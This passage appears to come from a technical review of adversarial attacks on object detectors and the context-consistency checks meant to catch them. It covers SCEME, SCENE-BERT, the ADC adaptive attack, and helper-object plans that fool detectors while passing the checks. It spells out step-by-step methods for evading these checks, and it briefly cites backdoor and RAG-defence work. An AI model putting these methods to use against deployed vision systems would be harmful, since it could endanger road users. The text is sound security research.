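Unlike SCEME's results, SCENE-BERT's are not broken down by number of objects. Yin's group expected a language model to do better on complicated scenes because they give it more words as context. The only evidence, the comparison between the two datasets, suggests the opposite. Every SCENE-BERT score is lower on COCO, which has over three times as many objects per image as the other dataset. COCO also has four times as many labels, so the number of objects may have little to do with the drop. The scoring rule may also contribute, since a longer sentence has more words that could get a low confidence by chance, even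 when every label is right.

### Attacks that one check caught and the other missed

Although SCEME scored better overall, Yin and colleagues found attacks that only SCENE-BERT detected. In one image, the attack made the detector label a peacock as a boat, with another bird and a person in view. In another, it made the detector label one of two horses as a dining table, with a person present. They suspect that SCEME's auto-encoders relied more on the object's appearance than on its surroundings, which would fit how well SCEME did on region vectors alone.

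The paper describes both results as obvious violations of context. That's hard to dispute for a dining table beside a horse. But a boat, a bird and a person make up an ordinary harbour scene, and the three labels pass together in the previous section's invented co-occurrence table. SCENE-BERT may have learned finer distinctions from the training photographs, or the objects may have been in unusual cells. The paper doesn't discuss this.

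SCENE-BERT also missed some attacks because the resulting list of objects was still plausible. In one case, an attack turned a person into a horse, and the detector reported a person and a horse, which is a common pair. In another, an attack turned a keyboard into a laptop on a desk that already had a laptop and a mouse. More generally, Yin and colleagues accept that an attack such as bus to car will get through, and they call this a fundamental limitation of their approach.

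### Do consistent errors do less harm?

They argue that such attacks are harder to construct, because the attacker has to satisfy the context as well as fool the detector, and that other kinds of check can cover the gap. They also argue that context-consistent errors matter less. A self-driving car that mistakes a bus for a car is unlikely to hit it, whereas one that mistakes a speed limit sign in the middle of a road for a stop sign could cause a disaster. They add that mistaking a stop sign for a yield sign may not lead to an accident.

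This point has some merit, because objects found in the same places often call for the same response. For example, a driver should avoid hitting either a car or a bus.

But exceptions are easy to imagine. Suppose a pedestrian is waiting at the kerb near other people and cars, and an attack makes the detector report the pedestrian as a fire hydrant. Hydrants stand on pavements among people and cars, so a check based on labels and a 3 by 3 grid would probably not flag the change. A driving program that allows for pedestrians stepping into the road, but treats hydrants as fixed, might not slow down. Hiding attacks are an even simpler example. Yin and colleagues note that removing one person from a group hardly changes the context, but that person might be the one crossing in front of the car.

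An out-of-context error isn't necessarily dangerous, either. A car reported as a boat is badly out of context, but a program that brakes for any large obstacle would treat it correctly. The danger depends on how much the system's response to the false label differs from the correct response to the true one, while a consistency check measures how unusual a combination of labels is. Unusual combinations are often dangerous, as with the speed limit sign, but the experiments don't show how often, because they count detected attacks and don't measure consequences.

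### False alarms on genuine scenes

Yin and colleagues show a genuine photograph that SCENE-BERT reported as an attack. The photograph has a boat in it and a person lying on a cow. The object detector had labelled everything correctly, but boats and cows almost never appeared together in the training set.

How much this matters depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system processes 100,000 images, of which 100 contain an attack. The check catches 90% of attacks and flags 5% of genuine images. It then raises 90 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones (5% of 99,900), so fewer than 2% of its alarms are real. In general:

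```
P(attack given alarm) = d·b / [ d·b + f·(1 − b) ]
```

Here b is the share of images that contain an attack, d is the share of attacks the check catches, and f is the share of genuine images it flags. Catching every attack would barely raise the share of alarms that are real, since 100 out of 5,095 is still under 2%. For half the alarms to be real when the check catches the original 90% of attacks, it could flag at most about 0.09% of genuine images.

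Computer security researchers faced this problem long before. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for intrusion detection systems. People have continued to ignore how rare attacks are. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that researchers still lacked a clear idea of how low the false alarm rate has to be. ROC-AUC makes the mistake easier to make because it doesn't change with the share of attacks and it counts thresholds that nobody would use. In an example from *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020), where one class is a hundred times as common as the other, the ROC curve looks excellent, but so few of the alarms are real that the classifier would be impractical for many security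 applications.

To their credit, Li and colleagues did report results at low false alarm rates, for 1,000 perturbed stop signs that Faster R-CNN had mislabelled:

| Clean regions flagged | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caught by Feature Squeezing | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% | 8% |
| Caught by SCEME, region vectors only | 33% | 52% | 64% | 83% | 91% |
| Caught by SCEME, full profiles | 54% | 67% | 74% | 89% | 93% |

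This is the best evidence in either paper that explicit context helps. At the 0.1% setting, where a working system would need to operate, the gates raise the share of stop signs caught from a third to over half. At the 10% setting, they add almost nothing.

The percentages in the top row are shares of regions, and an image has many regions. If 200 regions in a clean image each had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, about 18% of clean images would contain at least one. Neighbouring regions probably tend to produce false alarms together, which would lower the figure, but it could still be far above 0.1%. *ADC* reports a test of SCEME on whole images, with the threshold set to flag 10% of the clean ones. SCEME still missed 19.9% of ordinary misclassification attacks on VOC and 11.9% on COCO. With one attack per thousand images, as in the invented example, over 99% of the alarms would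 be false.

Some users would also get more false alarms than others. A camera that overlooks a boat ramp next to a stop sign would set off the check every time someone launched a boat. Yin and colleagues suggest reducing such errors with a larger training set, for instance by adding descriptions of scenes from ordinary text. That should work for boats and cows, but it would also make the check accept a boat beside a stop sign, so the attacker at the junction would no longer need to alter the stop sign.

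## Attacks optimised against the check itself, October 2021

Li and colleagues tested SCEME against attackers who knew everything about Faster R-CNN but took no account of SCEME. In October 2021 a group that included four of SCEME's authors published ADC, an attack designed to fool the detector and get past SCEME at the same time.

### Testing a defence against an attacker who knows about it

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker designs after the defence is complete, using knowledge of how the defence works. Under this definition, the only limit on the attacker is the threat model, which sets out what an attacker can know and change.

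Older attacks can fail against a new defence because nobody has adapted them to it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) therefore describes resistance to non-adaptive attacks as "necessary but not sufficient". Methods for detecting attacks had a particularly poor record. *TriShieldRAG* (2026), a paper on defences for AI systems that look up documents, recounts that Carlini and Wagner defeated ten proposed detection methods by optimising against the statistic each one measured.

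Li and colleagues cited Carlini and Wagner's work for the point that many detection methods work only on small, simple image collections. They also tested SCEME against a one-step version of their usual many-step attack. Its ROC-AUC for misclassification rose slightly on VOC, to 0.947, and fell slightly on COCO, to 0.915. Neither version was designed to evade SCEME, so these scores are a poor guide to how it would perform against an attack that was.

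By 2020 nearly all new defences came with some kind of adaptive test, but the tests were often weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past all thirteen recent defences they examined. One was a consistency check for speech recognition. It transcribed the first part of a recording separately and compared the result with the start of the full transcript, on the assumption that an attack would make them disagree. Tramèr and colleagues optimised the perturbation to produce the false sentence in the full transcript and its opening words in the partial one. With no limit on the perturbation's size, they fooled both the recogniser and the check every time. The check made the attack only slightly harder, raising the median distortion from 41 to 46 on a scale of 65,536.

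### How ADC works

ADC stands for "Adversarial attacks against object Detection that evade Context consistency checks". *ADC* presents its attack as the first adaptive attack on consistency checks. That seems right for object detectors, although the speech attack came earlier.

Ideally, the attacker would look for a single perturbation ΔI that solves this problem:

```
minimise     Lcls(P, C*) + α · Σi Lrecon( fi, AEci(fi) )
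subject to   ‖ΔI‖ ≤ τ
```

Lcls is low when the label probabilities P match C\*, the list of labels the attacker wants. Lrecon is SCEME's anomaly score for region i. It is low when AEci, the auto-encoder for the region's reported label ci, can reconstruct the region's context profile fi. The constant α sets the check's weight relative to the detector, and τ is the perturbation budget.

The attacker can't minimise this sum directly, partly because the choice of auto-encoder depends on the label. While the detector still reports a car, the region's profile goes to the car auto-encoder, and lowering that error would only make the region a more convincing car. When the label changes to boat, the boat auto-encoder takes over and the anomaly score changes abruptly. The auto-encoders are also separate from the detector, with no connection through which to calculate how each pixel affects the anomaly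 score. (An attacker who knows both networks could presumably connect them, so this second obstacle looks more practical than fundamental.)

ADC therefore approximates a solution in three steps:

1. The attacker perturbs the image for ten rounds, much as in TOG, until the detector gives the victim object its target label. This settles which auto-encoder will test each region.
2. The attacker leaves the image alone and adjusts the context profiles, within a small limit, so that the auto-encoders reconstruct them better. This gives a set of target profiles that SCEME should accept.
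3. The attacker perturbs the image again to bring its real profiles closer to the target profiles while keeping the labels in C\*. The total perturbation must stay within the budget, which was 10 in the experiments.

Steps 2 and 3 took only one round each. With the published step size, step 3 changed each pixel value by at most 1 on a 0 to 255 scale. If a change that small got past SCEME, its context profiles are probably about as easy to manipulate as the detector's labels.

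### No labels for the other objects

C\* is a victim-only plan. Unlike the explicit attack plans that followed in December 2021, ADC never chooses a helper object. At the road junction, the attacker would ask for a boat, a stop sign and a person, and rely on steps 2 and 3 to get this odd combination past SCEME.

Helper objects still sometimes appear as by-products of lowering the anomaly score. In one example, the attack was meant to turn a car into a TV monitor, and the detector also reported part of the car park as a table. In another, the car became a bicycle and a person appeared in an overlapping box. Both additions suit the target label.

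*ADC* gives no count of how often this happened, so it is unclear whether ADC usually makes the reported scene more plausible or just finds feature values that SCEME accepts. In the second case, the detector could still report a boat beside a stop sign, and a check based on the labels might catch it. The experiments cover only SCEME, so they don't show whether ADC would get past a co-occurrence matrix or SCENE-BERT.

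### Fooling and bypass rates

The fooling rate in these experiments is the share of all attempts that fool the detector in the intended way. The bypass rate is the share of those successful attempts that SCEME fails to flag when its threshold is set to flag 10% of clean images. The group chose target labels at random for misclassification and appearing attacks. On COCO they used only 11 labels, as Li's group had.

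The "plain attack" below aims only to fool the detector. In the gray-box setting, the attacker knows SCEME's design but not its weights or training data, and computes the perturbation on a surrogate copy trained on other images. Each cell gives the fooling rate, then the bypass rate, in per cent.

| Dataset and attack | Plain attack | ADC, white-box | ADC, gray-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, misclassification | 97.0 / 19.9 | 88.6 / 90.5 | 88.1 / 92.3 |
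| VOC, hiding | 98.6 / 30.1 | 98.6 / 87.2 | 85.3 / 86.6 |
| VOC, appearing | 90.5 / 43.6 | 68.2 / 96.4 | 68.1 / 96.4 |
| COCO, misclassification | 93.1 / 11.9 | 86.9 / 83.7 | 76.3 / 83.9 |
| COCO, hiding | 97.3 / 11.2 | 90.8 / 75.5 | 90.8 / 75.9 |
| COCO, appearing | 78.1 / 19.4 | 66.4 / 86.1 | 60.5 / 86.0 |

The paper's abstract reports a fooling rate of over 85% and a bypass rate of over 80% "in most cases". That is fair for the white-box results, although ADC's appearing attacks fooled the detector only about two-thirds of the time. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all attempts that both fooled the detector and bypassed the check. For misclassification on VOC, this share rose from 19% with the plain attack to 80% with white-box ADC.

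At this threshold, 90% of clean VOC images passed the check. Images in which white-box ADC had changed an object's label also passed 90.5% of the time, so SCEME barely distinguished them from clean images. Images in which an appearing attack succeeded passed more often than clean ones. Raising the threshold to reduce false alarms would let more attacks through.

The gray-box bypass rates are almost the same as the white-box ones, so keeping SCEME's weights secret gave it little protection. But the surrogate had the same design as the system under attack and was trained on images from the same collection. This makes transfer much easier than between different detectors, where most of the attempts described earlier failed.

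### Changing only the victim object's pixels

In most of these experiments, the attacker could change pixels anywhere in the image. The group also ran a white-box version of ADC that could change only one object or one patch of background. This is a fairer test of SCEME's claims because SCEME's original tests had the same restriction. Each cell below gives the fooling rate, the bypass rate and their product, in per cent.

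| Dataset and attack | Whole image | Target region only |
|---|---|---|
| VOC, misclassification | 88.6 / 90.5 / 80.2 | 66.7 / 88.7 / 59.2 |
| VOC, hiding | 98.6 / 87.2 / 86.0 | 88.6 / 89.3 / 79.2 |
| VOC, appearing | 68.2 / 96.4 / 65.7 | 34.5 / 95.2 / 32.9 |
| COCO, misclassification | 86.9 / 83.7 / 72.7 | 67.2 / 88.0 / 59.2 |
| COCO, hiding | 90.8 / 75.5 / 68.6 | 90.8 / 80.9 / 73.5 |
| COCO, appearing | 66.4 / 86.1 / 57.1 | 43.1 / 89.5 / 38.6 |

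The restriction reduced the success of appearing attacks most, halving the share that achieved both goals on VOC. The success rate of misclassification attacks fell by 21 percentage points on VOC and about 14 on COCO, but they still achieved both goals 59% of the time. For hiding attacks, the rate fell by 7 points on VOC and rose by 5 on COCO. The COCO hiding result may be unreliable, because the published fooling rate is exactly 90.82% in the white-box, gray-box and restricted tests, which would be an unlikely coincidence.

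*ADC* attributes the pattern to context. An attack that changes a single object is more likely to make the scene inconsistent if it adds a false label than if it hides the object, which generally leaves the scene consistent. The paper concludes that a context-aware attack must also perturb other regions.

The separate rates don't support this very well. If the restricted attacks had left more inconsistencies for SCEME to find, the bypass rate should have fallen. It fell by less than two points for misclassification and appearing attacks on VOC and rose in the other four comparisons. Almost all the loss was in the fooling rate. A simpler explanation is that the attacker had fewer pixels to work with. The untouched surroundings may also have helped Faster R-CNN keep the correct label.

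Context could still have played a part. The bypass rate leaves out attacks that failed to fool the detector, and those may have been the ones that fitted their surroundings worst. ADC also optimises against the detector and the check at the same time, so difficulty with the check could have reduced its success against the detector. The published comparison doesn't include a plain attack limited to the same region, which would help to separate these explanations. If that attack's fooling rate fell just as far, the shortage of pixels would probably be the cause.

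### Victim pixels and victim label

An attacker who changes only the car's pixels may still affect the detector's and the check's results for the rest of the scene. Li and colleagues show an image in which an attack on a horse altered the context profile of a nearby person, and SCEME wrongly flagged the person as perturbed. They report that this rarely happened. An attacker can also change pixels all over the image to change one label.

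The labels in an attack's plan determine whether it is victim-only, regardless of where the altered pixels are, so the misclassification attacks in both columns of the table qualify. The experiment compares two areas in which the attacker may change pixels, so it doesn't show whether leaving the stop sign's label unchanged exposes the boat as part of an attack. Testing that would require allowing changes to the same pixels in every attack and comparing plans with and without helper objects.

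### More objects, fewer successes

ADC's combined success rate on COCO tended to fall as the number of objects in the image rose. The group suspects that more objects make it harder to perturb the victim object and all the others in a consistent way.

This is plausible, but crowded images also tend to have smaller objects, which may make the detector harder to fool. More objects may mean more chances of an alarm, since SCEME flags the whole image if any region exceeds the threshold. The plot combines the fooling and bypass rates, so it can't show which of these effects matters most.

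The trend also differs from SCEME's results against plain misclassification attacks on COCO, where detection got worse as the number of objects rose from one to four, then improved. Extra objects may therefore hinder attackers who try to satisfy the check more than they help expose attackers who ignore it.

### Do informed attackers always win?

In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) later compared eleven other defences against adversarial patches, which are visible patterns placed on or near an object. Adaptive attacks got past many of the defences, but those with complex or random components held up better, as did those that look for properties common to all patches.

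*AdROD* (2026) describes a defence for self-driving cars that uses a varied set of generated detectors. In one adaptive test, the attacker tried to hide an object while making the detectors respond to it in similar ways, but these goals conflicted. ADC's two goals conflicted much less for misclassification, where adding the second goal lowered the fooling rate by only six to eight points. But AdROD's results come from its designers, and Tramèr's group found that designers often test their defences against adaptive attacks that are too weak.

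Robots that write out a plan before acting offer a closer parallel to ADC. *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) tests a check that compares the plan with the user's instruction, mostly by matching the objects they name. When the attacker restored the correct object's name in the corrupted plan, the check's ROC-AUC fell to 0.493, about as good as guessing. When the attacker also corrected the other details the check examined, it fell to 0.259, meaning corrupted plans usually scored as more consistent than genuine ones. The paper treats this as a limit on checks that match names and does not rule out consistency checks in general.

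## Adding helper objects, December 2021

In December 2021 Cai and colleagues argued that an attacker who wants a detector to report a boat can benefit from relabelling a nearby stop sign too, even if the detector has no consistency check to flag the mismatch. Their reasoning was that detectors use context when they label objects, so a detector should be easier to push towards "boat" if the rest of the reported scene suits a boat. They introduced the term "helper" for the objects that provide this support, and tested the idea on eight detectors, none of which had a consistency check.

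### Do detectors use context?

Faster R-CNN, SSD and YOLO all process the whole image in one pass, so distant pixels can affect an object's label. In *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection* (2019), Saha, Subramanya and colleagues measured how strong this effect can be. They put a square patch in the top-left corner of each image, covering less than 6% of its area. They optimised the patch to make YOLOv2 miss one kind of object, such as trains, using only images in which no object of that kind touched the patch. Mean average precision on VOC fell from 76.04% to 55.42%. It was 76.33% with a plain white patch and 76.20% with random noise.

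Making the detector rely less on an object's surroundings weakened the attack. When Saha and colleagues penalised YOLOv2 during training for relying on regions outside an object's box, it was almost as accurate on clean images (75.83%), and its accuracy under attack was 61.31%. They also tried a version whose later layers could combine much less of the image. It was much less accurate on clean images (59.55%), but adding a patch made almost no difference (59.57%).

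So distant pixels clearly matter, but this doesn't show that YOLOv2 has learned which objects belong together. When the researchers pasted an out-of-context object into the corner instead of an optimised patch, precision hardly changed, at 75.93%. The optimised patch may simply exploit the detector's wide field of view. On the other hand, most objects in these photographs were probably clear enough to recognise without context. Context might matter more once a perturbation has corrupted an object's appearance, which is the situation Cai's group had in mind.

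More direct evidence about co-occurrence comes from a different task. In *ConSeg*, Abbasi, Gong and colleagues (2025) studied backdoor attacks on segmentation models, which label every pixel. In a backdoor attack, the attacker tampers with the training data to plant an error. They found that a model more easily mislabels one class as another if the two often appear together. In a controlled comparison, exploiting co-occurrence raised the success rate for every architecture tested. But the comparison was with leaving out that step altogether, rather than with using unrelated classes, so it is hard to tell how much the choice of classes mattered. A backdoored model has also learned its error in training, whereas Cai's group attacked detectors trained on clean data.

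### From context graphs to an attack plan

Cai and colleagues recorded the context of each dataset in three graphs, each with one node per label. The co-occurrence graph holds a row-normalised co-occurrence matrix. For each pair of labels, the distance graph holds the distribution of distances between the centres of their boxes, and the size graph holds the distribution of heights and widths of one label's boxes when the other label is present.

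The attacker uses these graphs to write a longer attack plan:

```
X'c = [x1', x2', ..., xn']
```

As before, x1' is the target label. The other entries may now differ from the original labels, and n may be larger than the number of objects in the image, because the plan can include phantom objects.

The attacker draws each helper's label at random, using the probabilities in the target label's row of the matrix. An attacker who wants the detector to report the car at the junction as a boat would use the boat row. With the probabilities in the invented table from earlier, the attacker would relabel the stop sign as a person in 70% of draws, a bird in 21% and a car in 9%.

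The draws are independent of one another once the target label is fixed:

```
p(x2', ..., xn' given x1') = p(x2' given x1') · ... · p(xn' given x1')
```

Cai's group made this simplification because estimating how often whole groups of labels appear together would take far more data. But it means two helpers can each suit the target label without suiting each other, like the bird and the car in the earlier example. Two draws from the invented boat row produce that pair about 4% of the time. This didn't matter in the experiment because the detectors had no consistency check.

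The attacker first relabels objects already in the image and adds phantom objects only if the plan needs more helpers. It places each phantom at the mean distance from the victim object, taken from the distance graph, and gives it the mean height and width from the size graph, all scaled to the image's diagonal. To use invented values, if the diagonal were 625 pixels, the mean distance 0.2 and the mean box 0.16 high and 0.12 wide, the phantom's centre would be 125 pixels from the victim object's centre and its box would be 100 pixels high and 75 wide. The paper gives no rule for choosing the phantom's direction from the victim object.

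In the paper's main illustration, the attacker wants the detector to label a bird as a table. The co-occurrence graph gives a chair a probability of 0.46 when a table is present, so the attacker plans to make the detector label a second bird as a chair, and then to add a phantom chair.

### One more helper after each failure

The attacker first uses TOG to compute a perturbation for the victim-only plan, submits the image and checks the labels and boxes the detector returns. If the attack fails, the attacker adds one helper to the plan, computes a new perturbation within the same budget and tries again. With a limit of five helpers, this takes at most six queries. The attacker uses the detector's outputs only to decide when to stop, whereas conventional query-based attacks use hundreds or thousands of outputs to work out how to change the image.

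This test used the same 500 images per dataset and the same two surrogates, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, as the earlier victim-only test. The six black-box detectors were RetinaNet, Libra R-CNN, FoveaBox, FreeAnchor, DETR and Deformable DETR, the last two of which use transformers. The perturbation budgets were 10, 20 and 30. In an image with two objects, one is the victim and only the other can become a helper, so a plan with five helpers would need four phantoms.

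Success again depended only on the victim object, which had to be detected with the target label in a box with an IoU above 0.3. The helpers didn't have to appear as planned, or at all.

To test whether context itself mattered, the researchers also ran the attack with random labels and locations for the helpers. Each cell below gives the fooling rates in per cent for the victim-only attack, random helpers and context-chosen helpers, in that order. The first two detectors are the surrogates.

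| Dataset, budget | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv3 | RetinaNet | FoveaBox | DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, 10 | 40.0 / 52.4 / 55.8 | 53.8 / 69.2 / 75.6 | 13.8 / 19.4 / 22.6 | 22.2 / 31.6 / 33.6 | 9.6 / 17.4 / 20.2 |
| VOC, 20 | 65.2 / 74.4 / 78.6 | 67.8 / 83.8 / 87.2 | 24.0 / 31.0 / 35.2 | 34.4 / 46.2 / 51.6 | 14.4 / 28.0 / 34.0 |
| COCO, 10 | 29.0 / 40.2 / 41.2 | 32.2 / 48.4 / 54.4 | 7.4 / 11.2 / 12.0 | 11.6 / 14.6 / 18.6 | 3.4 / 6.2 / 10.8 |
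| COCO, 20 | 51.8 / 60.6 / 64.4 | 49.2 / 66.4 / 70.0 | 13.4 / 20.6 / 20.8 | 22.0 / 31.4 / 35.4 | 8.8 / 20.2 / 20.0 |

### Most of the gain came with random helpers

The paper's abstract reports an improvement of up to 20 percentage points from using context, measured by comparing helpers chosen by context with no helpers. The largest improvement over random helpers was 8.8 points.

On average across all 48 combinations of detector, dataset and budget, the victim-only attack succeeded 29.9% of the time, the attack with random helpers 39.9% and the attack with context-chosen helpers 43.6%. Random helpers, which were related to the target label only by chance, therefore achieved about 10 of the 13.7 points that context-chosen helpers gained over the victim-only attack. On the black-box detectors alone, the three averages were 22.0%, 31.0% and 34.8%.

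The remaining advantage of 3.7 points is small but probably real. With 500 images, a fooling rate of 35% has a standard error of about 2 points, so a difference of this size in one cell could easily be chance. But context-chosen helpers did better than random ones in 46 of the 48 comparisons. The comparisons aren't independent, since they reuse the same images, but chance alone would be unlikely to produce such a consistent pattern. The experiment changed the helpers' labels and placement together, so it doesn't show whether the distance and size graphs contributed anything.

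Even this advantage may not come entirely from the detector's use of scene context. Many objects appear with others of the same kind, and the co-occurrence graph includes those pairs, so context-chosen helpers should repeat the target label more often than random ones do. In one successful attack, which turned a person into a bird, the helper was another bird. It may simply be easier to push several parts of an image towards one label than towards different ones. In their later zero-query paper, Cai and colleagues report that the success rate falls when an object overlapping or very close to the victim object is given any label other than the target label.

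### What did the extra attempts contribute?

The victim-only attack had one attempt per image, while the attacks with helpers had up to six. Their first attempt used the victim-only plan, so they should have succeeded on nearly every image where the victim-only attack did, and later attempts could only add successes. The attacks with helpers were therefore almost certain to look better, whatever effect the helpers had.

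The extra attempts didn't need to be very effective to explain the gain from random helpers. On the black-box detectors, the failure rate fell from 78.0% to 69.0%. If every one of the five extra attempts rescued the same share q of the remaining failures, then:

```
78.0 · (1 − q)^5 = 69.0, so q ≈ 0.024
```

Every change to the plan produces a different perturbation, and some of these might transfer by luck. Each new attempt would have had to turn only about one failure in 40 into a success.

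Random helpers could also affect context. Relabelling the stop sign removes a clue that the victim object is a car, even if the new label doesn't suit a boat. In that case, part of the 10-point gain would come from disrupting the original context, and the last 3.7 points from choosing helper labels that fit the target.

Two further tests would help separate these explanations: six attempts with the victim-only plan, each using a different perturbation, and a single attempt with the five-helper plan. Cai and colleagues report neither in their transfer-attack paper.

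The researchers report that success grew as more helpers were allowed, with the first few making the most difference, and levelled off at four or five. They suggest that too many helpers could weaken the effect on the victim object, since all the changes have to fit within one perturbation budget. That's plausible, but the plateau is weak evidence for it. Because the attack stops at the first success, allowing another helper can't lower the success rate. The curve would also flatten if the helpers did nothing, because the images left after several failures would tend to be the hardest.

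### How similar are the two datasets' graphs?

An attacker may not know which photographs the defender used to train a detector. To see whether this matters, Cai and colleagues compared the co-occurrence matrices of VOC and COCO for the 20 labels they share. The average correlation between corresponding rows was 0.90, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship. They concluded that an attacker could use either matrix in place of the other.

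The average correlation of 0.90 may exaggerate the similarity, because people appear with almost everything in both datasets. For example, a label's row might be 0.6 for person and 0.1, 0, 0.2 and 0.1 for four other labels in one matrix, and 0.6, 0.1, 0.2, 0 and 0.1 in the other. The correlation between these invented rows is 0.82. Without the person entry it is −1, because the most common of the other labels in each row is the least common in the other row. The published average doesn't show how much of the 0.90 depends on the person column.

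Taking the graphs from a different dataset than the detectors' training data did no obvious harm to the attacks, at least between two collections of everyday photographs. All eight detectors were trained on COCO photographs, but for VOC images the group took its graphs from VOC. Helpers chosen by context beat random ones by an average of 4.3 points on VOC, compared with 3.2 on COCO, where the graphs came from the same photographs as the detectors' training.

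### A stronger attack without helpers

Two members of the group later worked on the problem with a new co-author. *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction* (Cai, Tan and Asif, 2023) uses the same two surrogates, budgets and definition of success, but describes no helper objects. It focuses on how to combine the surrogates' losses.

For the same kind of attack, YOLOv3's loss was nearly 60 times as large as Faster R-CNN's. If the attacker simply adds the two losses, the perturbation mostly serves to fool YOLOv3. The helper attack had given Faster R-CNN's loss four times the weight of YOLOv3's, which would still leave YOLOv3's about 15 times as large. The new method gives each surrogate's loss Li a weight αi that makes the weighted losses equal at the start:

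```
αi = (L1 + L2 + ... + LN) / (N · Li)
```

With two losses of 60 and 1, the weights are about 0.51 and 30.5, and both weighted losses are 30.5.

The attacker can then query the black-box detector and adjust the weights after each failure. These are the fooling rates on VOC with a budget of 10, in per cent:

| Attack | RetinaNet | Libra R-CNN | FoveaBox | FreeAnchor | DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
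| Victim-only, one attempt | 13.8 | 9.2 | 22.2 | 27.4 | 9.6 |
| Context-chosen helpers, up to six attempts | 22.6 | 20.4 | 33.6 | 39.2 | 20.2 |
| Balanced losses, no queries | 30.9 | 33.4 | 27.2 | 36.0 | 12.2 |
| Balanced losses, then up to five queries | 53.2 | 56.6 | 47.2 | 57.4 | 29.0 |

Averaged over both datasets and all three budgets, balancing the losses without queries succeeded 32.1% of the time on these five detectors, compared with 32.5% for context-chosen helpers. Adding queries raised the average to 55.0%. On VOC at a budget of 10, balancing also raised the fooling rate on Faster R-CNN from the earlier 40.0% to 71.1%. Unbalanced losses were therefore probably an important reason for the victim-only attack's modest white-box results, along with the number of objects and the need to fool two detectors.

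The 2023 experiments also come close to the missing test of repeated attempts. When Cai and colleagues started from equal weights and only adjusted them after queries, the average success rate in the same VOC setting rose from 9.8% to 24.2%, so extra attempts can more than double the success rate without helpers. The comparison is imperfect because their attacker chose new weights by measuring how they changed the black-box detector's loss, while the helper attack used queries only to check whether it had succeeded.

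Helpers may still be useful against some detectors. In every setting, they beat balancing without queries on FoveaBox and DETR but lost to it on RetinaNet and Libra R-CNN. DETR's transformer compares distant parts of an image, so it might be more sensitive to the rest of the scene. But random helpers raised its average fooling rate from 10.8% to 20.8%, and context-chosen helpers raised it to 24.4%, only slightly more. Neither paper tests helpers together with balanced losses, which would show whether a consistent scene adds anything to an attack that already uses its surrogates well.

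## Planning the whole scene without feedback, 2022

The attack with added helpers had to query the black-box detector, because the attacker changed the plan only after seeing an attempt fail. A defender can block these queries or notice the repeated attempts. In 2022 Cai and colleagues therefore proposed a zero-query version, in which the attacker makes one attempt per image and never learns the outcome. They also added an explicit consistency check to each detector, which the earlier experiments lacked. To succeed, the attacker has to choose a plausible label for every object in advance.

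### When a list of labels passes

The check is the simple pair test from earlier, with an adjustable threshold η. Every pair of labels in the list needs a count above η in the co-occurrence matrix G:

```
G(i, j) > η   for every two different labels i and j in the list
```

In the paper's terms, the labels must form a fully connected subgraph of the co-occurrence graph. A list with three different labels needs three links, and a list with six needs 15.

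The experiments seem to use a threshold of zero, since the paper defines success in terms of labels that never appear together in the training images.

A list can pass even if no photograph contains all of its labels. Cai and colleagues write that person, boat and water must appear together in the training data because the three labels are fully connected, but three different photographs could each contain one of the pairs.

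### Choosing the easiest labels in advance

Several plans may pass the check for the same image, but some are easier to carry out. To choose between them, the attacker uses a perturbation success probability matrix, M. The entry M(i, j) is the probability that an attack can change an object's label from i to j. The attacker measures these probabilities beforehand on a surrogate detector, for one attack method and one perturbation budget.

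The printed algorithm has three steps:

1. Put the target label t in the plan for the victim object.
2. Collect a set T of all labels whose count with t is above η.
3. For each other object, look up its current label a and choose the label b in T with the highest value of M(a, b).

The attacker then computes one perturbation for the whole plan, using much the same repeated update as TOG. Objects that substantially overlap the victim object also get the target label.

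Suppose the road junction has two cars and a stop sign, and the attacker wants the detector to report the first car as a boat. In the invented co-occurrence table from earlier, the labels that appear with boats are person (40), bird (12) and car (5). The table leaves out pairs with the same label, so boat itself is not an option here. The success matrix might contain these values, also invented:

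| Current label | Person | Car | Bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Stop sign | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

The second car stays a car, because keeping a label is usually easier than changing it. The stop sign becomes a bird, so the finished plan is boat, car and bird.

### Helpers that don't fit each other

That plan fails the check, because birds and cars have a count of zero. The algorithm tests each helper label only against the target label, although the definition of consistency covers every pair. It therefore guarantees that two of the three pairs are consistent when there are three objects, and five of the 15 pairs when there are six objects with different labels.

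The paper describes the algorithm's output as context-consistent, but consistency is guaranteed only for images with two objects. The description is least accurate when the target label is "person". In Cai and colleagues' VOC matrix, people appear with all 19 other labels, so step 2 excludes no labels. If the attacker then picks helper labels from T at random, as in the simpler version of the attack, the plan is no more likely to be consistent than one made of random labels.

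The paper also lists three ways to choose between consistent plans: take the highest success value for each object, the highest average, or the highest minimum. It uses the first for simplicity. Under the printed algorithm, picking the best label for each object also gives the highest average and the highest minimum, because the label chosen for one object doesn't limit the choices for the others. The three rules could lead to different plans only if the helpers had to be consistent with each other.

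### Raising the threshold to 5

With η = 5, the boat and the car no longer fit, because their count is 5 and the rule requires more than 5. T shrinks to person and bird. The second car becomes a person, and the stop sign still becomes a bird. Person and bird have a count of 8, so the new plan of boat, person and bird passes.

The stricter threshold makes the attack harder in one respect, because turning the second car into a person has a success value of only 0.5, compared with 0.9 for keeping it as a car. If the attacker's changes succeeded independently, the chance of getting both helpers right would fall from 63% to 35%.

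But the higher threshold fixes the flaw in the algorithm only by luck. At η = 10, the algorithm would still choose the same plan, which would then fail because of the person and the bird. The change also causes false alarms for the defender, since at η = 5 the check flags any genuine photograph of a car parked beside a boat.

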